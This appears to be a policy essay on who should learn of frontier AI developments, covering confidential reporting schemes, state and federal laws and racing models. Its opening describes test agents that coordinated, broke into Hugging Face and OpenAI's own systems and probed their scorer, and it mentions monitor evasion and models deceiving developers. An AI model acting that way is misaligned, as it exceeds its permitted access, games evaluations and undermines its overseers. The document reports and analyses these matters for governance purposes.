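In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how their test's automated scorer worked than in stealing the answers. The investigators had to read the agents' reasoning to find a motive like this, because a record of the break-in would not have been enough.

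They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans for preventing a repeat, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded events after 13 July, though the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued past that date. The public could therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the investigation, but very little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

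OpenAI planned for the outsiders to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice because of gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, all with the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

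The independent researchers could ask for more datasets but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The agreement did not allow them to ask whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and they could not have tested this without the model anyway.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. The investigators negotiated wording to mark the redactions. One note, for example, marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. This is much better than silent redaction because other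 researchers can see roughly what is missing and ask for it, though they still have to trust three people's judgement of what was important.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, having worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. The METR and Redwood investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Even with both reports available, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out what the company still had not disclosed.

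Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had deceived them. Larger groups of reviewers would have the same problem. If ten thousand researchers all ask the same model to read a safety case, they may share its blind spots, and the calculation that treats them as independent would greatly overstate their chances.

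The reviewers also overlap. METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and supplied two of the three investigators at OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation takes no payment for risk assessments, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units they normally bill for model use. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but a company that disliked a review could still offer less access next time, and METR can't do this work without access.

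### Whose experts advise the government

Kokotajlo's colleagues have since gone further than his 2025 essay. In 2026 they released Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. According to Planned Obsolescence, it calls for "total research transparency", in which almost everything an AI researcher can see or run would be open to everybody, but the model weights would stay secure. The team preferred this to three more restrictive regimes, largely because they thought it would lead to better regulation.

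One argument for telling the public is that officials need independent advice. Someone in government will have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which training methods to forbid. If the latest evidence is secret, officials can't show it to most scientists, so the only technical experts who know enough to advise them will be employees of the companies they regulate, who have an obvious conflict of interest. If the companies publish the evidence, anyone can analyse it, and officials can compare the results.

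In 2026, officials can consult METR as well as the companies. METR has studied internal models at four companies, works with the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. But it saw only what the companies agreed to show it, and they controlled what it could repeat. Officials who turn to METR therefore still depend on the companies, though less directly.

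A government could reduce this dependence without publishing anything by appointing a panel of outside scientists with security clearances. Suppose 20 panelists could read Larkfield's complete safety case, run the model and talk freely with one another. With the same invented numbers as before, they would have a 64% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 50% for 200 members of the public who read a redacted version. The panel could also ask follow-up questions, which METR could not do with its questionnaire, and Larkfield's rivals would learn nothing.

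Some members could come from those rivals. Planned Obsolescence suggests that researchers at competing companies may have the most relevant expertise and the best incentive to report bad practice. But they would also see Larkfield's secrets, and they might be less eager to find a fault that would justify rules for the whole industry.

The panel's main weakness is that the government picks its members. A president who wants AI to advance quickly can choose 20 well-qualified people who already think AI is safe. If they fall into four like-minded groups, their chance of finding the flaw drops to 19%, below the 32% for 20 independent outsiders with the redacted version. The public would have trouble noticing, because the evidence that would expose a poor panel is secret. A member who disagreed could resign in protest but could not publish her reasons. When a company publishes its safety case,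 anyone can criticize it without being invited.

Plan A acknowledges that requiring publication can also hinder research. A company that must publish every result may avoid tests that could make it look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour in its own models. It might run them more willingly if only a panel would see the results. How much this matters depends on whether the panel can order tests itself or must rely on the company to run them voluntarily.

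The METR author would like total research transparency but doesn't expect to get it, because the companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author hopes instead for a system built on outside auditors, with more of them working inside the companies.

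## Why reports should go to the government in confidence

An auditor inside a company can read only what its staff have written down, and staff may write less if they expect the public to read it. Suppose an AI developer, Larkfield, had to publish everything it recorded about its new system within a week. Its lawyers would want to approve the wording, its engineers might discuss their worst results in person instead of by email, and its managers might drop a test that could lead to an alarming headline. If the report went only to a regulator, Larkfield might file sooner and include more.

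People who favour government-only reporting have other reasons too. Their case rests on these claims:

- Developers report more fully when nobody will publish the report.
- Some of the details would help attackers, thieves or rivals.
- Early measurements are noisy, and the public would easily misread them.
- Only a government can act on the report, for instance by ordering a company to stop.

Supporters of confidential reporting conclude that the government should have the report and the public need not. But their claims, even if all true, support withholding only harmful or unreliable passages from the public. A company could still publish a good deal, so the conclusion about the public doesn't quite follow.

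### ARI's quarterly filings

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in 2026 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the fullest current design for confidential reporting. It proposes federal regulation of any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects this to cover only a handful of companies. The rules would apply to models a company uses internally as well as those it sells. The plan came soon after AI cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which highlighted a gap in federal oversight, according to Rocco in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*.

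Under this plan, companies would publish much of what they report, including test results when they release a model and safety frameworks that explain how they test for five kinds of risk and how they will respond. Reports on AI R&D automation would be confidential, and ARI gives three reasons for having a separate programme for them. First, automated research could speed up progress in every other dangerous area, perhaps faster than the regulator can revise its standards. Second, people oversee less of the work as automation grows, so reporting is best set up early. Third, companies hold the evidence on whether AI progress will accelerate out of control or stall, and they have an incentive to keep it private.

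Larkfield would file every quarter and would have four business days to report any material change in automation it discovered between quarters. The filings would rest on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Larkfield could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work is worth, but only as a supplement.

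Each filing would also describe how people supervise the AI, including the share of its output they examine. Under ARI's proposed test, whether this oversight is meaningful depends partly on whether people can and do step in before the AI's output enters the company's wider research, whether they have time to check each piece of work, and whether they have enough information to verify that the system is safe. A material-change filing would also list any safety measures the change triggered.

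ARI adapted this programme from two forms that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the quarterly 10-Q and the 8-K for important events in between. The SEC publishes both forms, but ARI would keep its versions confidential. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting AI incidents on the public 8-K and adding a section on AI to the annual 10-K. That scheme covers what is material to a company's business, not abstract capabilities, so Larkfield might not have to mention its milestone.

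The deadline of four business days also exists in current law. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that a public company has that long to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it determines that the incident is material to investors. It is usually clear when a break-in has happened, but automation can increase gradually, and ARI sets no figure for a material change. On Anthropic's own index, Claude's share of the company's research work rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August. If it rose evenly, that was about one point a week, and no single week would have stood out. The quarterly filings would show such a rise, but up to three months late.

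The public would see summaries from only one of the four categories of information in the filings, the one on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI considers this category less commercially sensitive than the others and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual aggregate report. A reader might therefore learn that Larkfield's staff check one in ten of the system's outputs without learning that the system does half of the research.

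ARI's stated case for confidentiality rests almost entirely on commercial sensitivity. In the blueprint, ARI does not argue that companies would be franker in private, though some of the proposed rules would encourage them to be. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and it could safely correct honest mistakes. If a filing looked odd, the regulator could examine the company's records itself or send in an accredited private verifier. In late October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that an ARI framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in building new models. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was still shaping the government's relationship with developers.

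The earlier *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a developer quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises or grows because AI has sped up the developer's research. Companies would therefore report dangers instead of levels of automation. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at organisations in China and the West.

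| | ARI | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A handful of large developers, to the US government | Frontier developers in any country, each to its home government |
| What prompts a report | The end of a quarter, or a material change in automation | A potentially catastrophic risk |
| What the report contains | Measures of automation and of human review | The risk, including what staff have observed in internal systems |
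| Deadline | Quarterly, or four business days | "Rapidly" |
| Status | Draft for a binding law | Recommendation |

Larkfield's March discovery would clearly call for a filing under ARI's plan, but the recommendation from Clymer and colleagues would let Larkfield stay silent until it saw a catastrophic risk. They want this reporting in place by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), with less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By "catastrophic" they mean able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They are unsure whether AI will ever cross this threshold.

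Clymer and colleagues' main reason for telling governments is what they call adaptation lag. Society's defences depend on how much time passes between a company telling the government about a capability and malicious people obtaining it. To gain time, they suggest that governments test internal models continuously and interview or survey companies' technical staff. An interview could reveal a problem that management left out of its report. Their recommendation doesn't mention the public.

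### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation provides the best-known evidence on whether confidentiality makes people franker. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

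The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme that promised leniency to people who reported mistakes. But pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Its analysts read each report, sometimes telephone the person who sent it, and then remove names, employers and other identifying details. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and they put de-identified reports in a database that anyone can search.

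NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years. It now receives around 100,000 a year, and the total has passed two million. Confidentiality doesn't explain all of this growth, because filing has become easier and there are more flights. Pilots can also file to protect themselves from penalties. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will normally waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days.

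The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other in the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA can't use the report to punish a pilot for an ordinary violation, but it can build a case from other evidence, such as radar records, and can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

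The history supports the claim that people say more in confidence, but it is weaker evidence for confidential reports to a regulator, because pilots wanted protection from the regulator more than from the public. They accepted publication once their names were removed, and publication has been useful. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, *Dallas Morning News* journalists searched the database and found several complaints about the aircraft that pilots had filed in the preceding months.

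AI companies would find NASA's method hard to copy. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals could probably guess which one had reported automating half of its research. Pilots also report their own mistakes, usually without a lawyer, while a report from Larkfield would go through the company's lawyers even if nobody planned to publish it. The closest equivalent in AI would be a Larkfield engineer writing to a neutral body about a failed test.

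Companies may also fear the regulator more than the public. Under ARI's plan, the government could temporarily halt a developer's work in an emergency, and what it learned from the filings could lead to stricter reporting duties. A promise not to punish truthful disclosures would help, but Larkfield's managers would still know that they could lose months of training by reporting frankly. Confidentiality therefore can't guarantee candour, and it seems likely to help most with results that would embarrass a company but not lead the regulator to intervene.

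Those results include many from tests for bad behaviour in models. Plan A calls for near-total openness, but it concedes that companies might avoid such tests if they had to publish the results. This concession matters because it counts against the paper's own position.

Skipping a test is also worse than leaving its result out of a filing, because an examiner may later find the omitted result in the company's records. If Larkfield never tests whether its system deceives people, there is no result to find. The regulator could prevent this by choosing some of the tests or running its own, as ARI proposes. But if the regulator can order the embarrassing tests, companies can't avoid them even when the results will be published, which weakens the argument for secrecy.

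### Readers who could misuse a report

There are good reasons to withhold particular passages of Larkfield's reports. Its safety case might describe which of the system's actions the monitoring software checks and which it ignores. That would help anyone trying to evade the monitor, and perhaps a later AI system trained on the document. Competitors could learn which research Larkfield considers promising from a report on how it divides its computing power.

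They don't justify withholding the rest. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls, under which the US government has published technical thresholds for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could look up the encryption key length or hardware performance that brought a product under the rules. The same approach might let Larkfield say that its system does half of the research, without describing the monitor.

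A confidential file can also leak. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make money. A regulator that received every frontier developer's filings would hold a collection more valuable than any single company's. ARI wants security that matches the sensitivity of the filings and relies on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to protect trade secrets. Those exemptions let the government refuse requests for the documents, but they don't prevent theft.

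### Would the news make rivals race harder?

Rivals might also respond to a milestone by taking more risks. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and found that the danger grew as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

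Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore overtake if

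s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety level down to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is unchanged, the chance is 20%.

Information can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities that are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the average lead is one-third and the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. But in a quarter of cases the lead is greater than 0.5, and the leader can be more careful than it would have been without the information. In this model, whether Larkfield's announcement would do harm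 depends largely on how far ahead Larkfield is.

The result depends on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that cutting safety increases speed. *Racing to the precipice* applies less to an industry in which several companies sell similar products a few months apart. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the advantage of being first is not especially strong. Enmity would then be low, and the leader could be safer with the same lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also compares races with unknown, private and public capabilities, and allows for differences in how decisive a small lead is.

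In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a more favourable view of openness by studying a different question, namely when two rival firms would each stop developing a dangerous technology. A firm that stops cannot restart. Developing the technology risks a disaster that would ruin both firms, but once both stop, they can keep earning money from what they have already built without further danger. Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from going a little further against the added risk of disaster. Beyond a certain point, it would prefer to stop, as long as its rival stops too.

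If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. A firm can safely stop first because it knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, though, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. With faster news they do stop, and Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, they overshoot by at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to internal deployment. The longer a company's internal capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down.

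Transparency isn't enough if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that suspects its rival may never stop. With very little trust, both race to disaster however quickly news travels. With moderate trust, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait and see whether the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when news travels faster still. In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes that a slowdown would need companies to share information and have tools to verify what they share. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to take part.

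The two models can both be right because the firms learn different things. In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, they learn how capable their rivals are, which a milestone report reveals, while in the model from Fudenberg and Koh they learn whether a rival has stopped. Neither model includes the general public. A regulator could privately tell rivals that Larkfield had paused, although they would then have to trust the regulator.

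Kokotajlo answers the racing argument by saying that rivals already race about as hard as they can and that foreign states will find out anyway. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, he is saying that companies have already cut safety almost as far as they are willing to, so news of a narrow lead can't make them cut much more. But some leaders say they would slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

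Records of companies' behaviour could help to settle this. If announcements make rivals cut corners, companies that were just behind should spend less time on safety tests after a rival announces a milestone, and should move staff or computing power away from safety work. If Kokotajlo is right, these measures should hardly change. A company that stopped a training run after verifying that its rival had stopped would be evidence for Fudenberg and Koh's view. But with so few companies, other causes would be difficult to rule out, and most of the records are internal. Experiments avoid these problems but simplify the race. One experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that the greatest danger from a public milestone may come from the companies that learn they are behind.

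### Early figures are easy to misread

Suppose Larkfield must report when its system does half of the research. The true figure is 45%, but the company's measurement has a typical error (one standard deviation) of five percentage points. Larkfield then has a 16% chance each quarter of wrongly reporting that it has reached the milestone. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in a year is about 50%. A regulator can amend its file when a correction arrives three months later, but by then a public announcement may have led investors to buy shares and legislators to call hearings.

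The errors in real figures may be larger. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. That supports caution about publishing a single number as fact. But CSET also says that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, and thinks that collecting existing indicators more systematically could give a much clearer picture.

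Confidentiality would also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Naam could question how much of OpenAI's research had been automated only because the company had published a chart. Officials can misread figures too, and if only they have the figures, an error may go uncorrected for longer. A company could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by publishing a range of estimates with the counting rule. The 50% chance of a false alarm comes partly from requiring a yes-or-no answer from an uncertain measurement.

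### Who can act on a report

A government can intervene in ways that nobody else can. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could order a developer to stop training or using a dangerous model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Clymer and colleagues likewise think that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly. If Larkfield's system were copying itself to outside computers, a public announcement would not help much unless someone had the authority to shut the system down.

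Other people can also act on slower dangers. Researchers can look for flaws in the safety case, hospitals can prepare for cyberattacks, and legislators can pass laws. Even if only the government can act in an emergency, it doesn't follow that only the government should know, because a public that learns of the danger can complain if officials do nothing.

The US government's review of new models shows how much can be kept secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government has kept its testing framework confidential, and that neither officials nor companies have to release the results or say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, has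 urged the White House to publish the framework.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before their release, but objects that unpublished criteria leave officials free to decide each case as they like. While the government was preparing the framework, it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. Although the shutdown shows that the government can stop a developer, it doesn't show that the government had a good reason to do so.

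ARI wants confidential filings, but it also complains that the administration is blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI's plan would keep Larkfield's figures secret but publish the standards for judging them. De Mooy proposes a similar approach for the existing review, in which the government would announce what level of computing power or ability, such as skill at automated hacking, triggers a review but keep its detailed test questions classified.

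## Who is told under present laws and pending federal bills

Lawmakers have mostly written disclosure rules for when a company releases a model or a model causes an accident. Larkfield's discovery fits neither case, because in March its system is still six months from sale and has hurt nobody. The company's duties therefore come from rules that address its situation only indirectly.

Suppose the discovery happens in March 2027. Larkfield used more than 10^26 operations to train the system and had over $500 million in revenue in 2026, so it is a "large frontier developer" under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The governor signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

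### California before the release

By March, anyone can read Larkfield's "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, the thresholds it has chosen for worrying results, and what it would do about those results. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

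Automating AI research is not on the list. Larkfield's milestone matters under SB 53 only if the company judges that a system doing half of its research makes one of those three outcomes more likely. Larkfield doesn't have to add an automation threshold to its framework, but if it did, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million for ignoring it.

Outsiders could still get a hint from the framework, because a developer that materially changes it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. If Larkfield responded to the March result by rewriting its rules on AI-written code, readers would see the change in April and might guess the cause. Larkfield could avoid this by not changing the framework.

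Cal OES should receive more information than the public does. A large developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developer can set a different "reasonable" schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, and the statute does not require Cal OES to agree. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

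However, the summary covers risk rather than automation, so Larkfield could probably comply by writing that it had assessed its internal systems and found the danger low, without mentioning that one of them now does half of the research. Cal OES might not notice the omission, because SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports but not their summaries. The law also gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer's systems or records.

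### Whether the summaries ever reach the public

The California Legislature exempted the internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law, so a researcher can't use that law to obtain Larkfield's. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. The statute allows Cal OES and the state's attorney general to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It gives no such permission for the internal-use summaries, so even the legislature that required the summaries may not see them.

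From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information that covers only critical safety incidents. The attorney general must produce a similar one about employees' complaints. SB 53 therefore gives the public no information about the internal-use summaries, not even how many were submitted. The two annual reports go to the Legislature and the governor, and SB 53 does not separately require anyone to publish them.

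Some information about internal systems could still appear in the annual reports. A developer that reports an incident must state whether it involved internal use, so Cal OES could publish a count of such cases. A Larkfield engineer's complaint about the new system might also be counted in the attorney general's report, but readers would not learn from either count what the system can do.

The Legislature made this choice knowingly. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an amendment to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. In its findings, the Legislature said that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, but also that public trust would benefit from more awareness of what frontier AI can do. An annual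 count of assessments, or of the companies that sent them, would hardly threaten public safety, so the stated reason is a better argument for keeping the summaries confidential than for leaving them out of the annual report.

### Incidents and the release report

Larkfield would have to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights, death or injury because a developer lost control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that came about. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially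 higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out many incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody reported any injuries and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the case would count under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes. Amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to the same Assembly analysis.

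Larkfield must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases the system in September. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. Researchers could then criticise the report, though they might not see the evidence behind it. The report need not reveal how much of Larkfield's research the system does or when the company first noticed. If Larkfield sold a weaker version, the report would cover that version. If it kept the system only for its own use, it would never have to publish one, because SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it for something other than developing or evaluating it.

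Between March and September, Larkfield may stay silent but may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. If a journalist asked in June how much of its research is now done by AI, Larkfield could lawfully decline to comment. A false answer might also be lawful, at least under SB 53, unless it was materially misleading about catastrophic risk or about how Larkfield follows its framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news stories, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was campaigning for stricter federal rules, but the text of the statute supports its objection. Reporters and the attorney general are also unlikely to become suspicious about a system they haven't heard of.

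### What the Carnegie study found missing

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with Scott Singer and others, Ziosi (2026) views SB 53 more favorably, as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stronger rules. Because AI changes so quickly, legislating early may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Much depends on how officials carry this out, including which companies they cover, how much detail they expect in a framework and how they sort incident information.

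Ziosi and her co-authors nevertheless conclude that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen the system of outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to possible recursive self-improvement, by which they mean AI that fully automates AI research and so might set off an intelligence explosion. The writers know the law well, and one has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic. They are also sympathetic to SB 53, so their listing recursive self-improvement as work still to be done suggests that the present law doesn't deal with it.

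SB 53's annual update procedure won't fill this gap. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The review does not extend to what those companies must report, so the Legislature would have to take up research automation on its own initiative.

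### New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, in time for Larkfield's discovery. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish an annual report.

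The faster deadline would not help anyone learn of Larkfield's milestone, since a system working well is not an incident. New York's office may scrutinize reports more closely than Cal OES does, because its parent department already supervises banks and insurers, but the office has not started this work yet.

Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier model safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks. Laws modeled on SB 53 would add authorities to Larkfield's list of recipients, but the public would not learn of a milestone any sooner.

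### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will, so European officials might hear of Larkfield's system before Larkfield knows what it can do. The Commission would learn that a large model is coming, but not how much research it can do. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protections.

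Information about capabilities comes mainly through the Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, around the time it puts a model on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that may create systemic risk, and is more explicit on this point than SB 53. Larkfield's September report should therefore address that ability.

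The public would see much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. Officials who read the full documents are legally required to keep them confidential. Unlike Cal OES, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

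It is less clear what Europe can require in the six months before the sale. Most of the Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before then. If Larkfield never sold the system, it could argue that many of the duties never began.

### The American rule that did not wait for release

The United States briefly had a reporting duty that began during training. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, weight security and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule in 2024 to collect this information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

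The order would have let officials ask about Larkfield's system in the spring, but no one else would have been told, because the reports were only for the government. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, described a country that relied mainly on faith in the companies and had no specific legal limits on what they could do with AI systems that AI had helped build. Ball was not asking for such limits.

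### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal began as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, companies with revenue above $500 million would publish a framework and a safety report before each release, and report accidents to CAISI. CAISI would also license private auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* says these auditors would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could also request the reports.

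On 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its structure from California, including the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers three ways a disaster could happen. The definition again omits research automation.

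If the July text had been fully in force in 2027, the Commerce Department would have received a confidential summary of Larkfield's internal-use risks by about June. The bill improves on SB 53 in some ways. Larkfield would need the Under Secretary for AI Security to agree before departing from the three-month schedule. The Under Secretary would have to review every summary, and state attorneys general who opted in would receive copies. But the summary would still cover catastrophic risk rather than automation, and the public would not see it. The annual report to Congress and the president, starting in 2028, would again cover only incidents, in anonymised form.

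Auditors would see more than the summaries contain. The bill has two kinds of audit:

- Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. "Large" here means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
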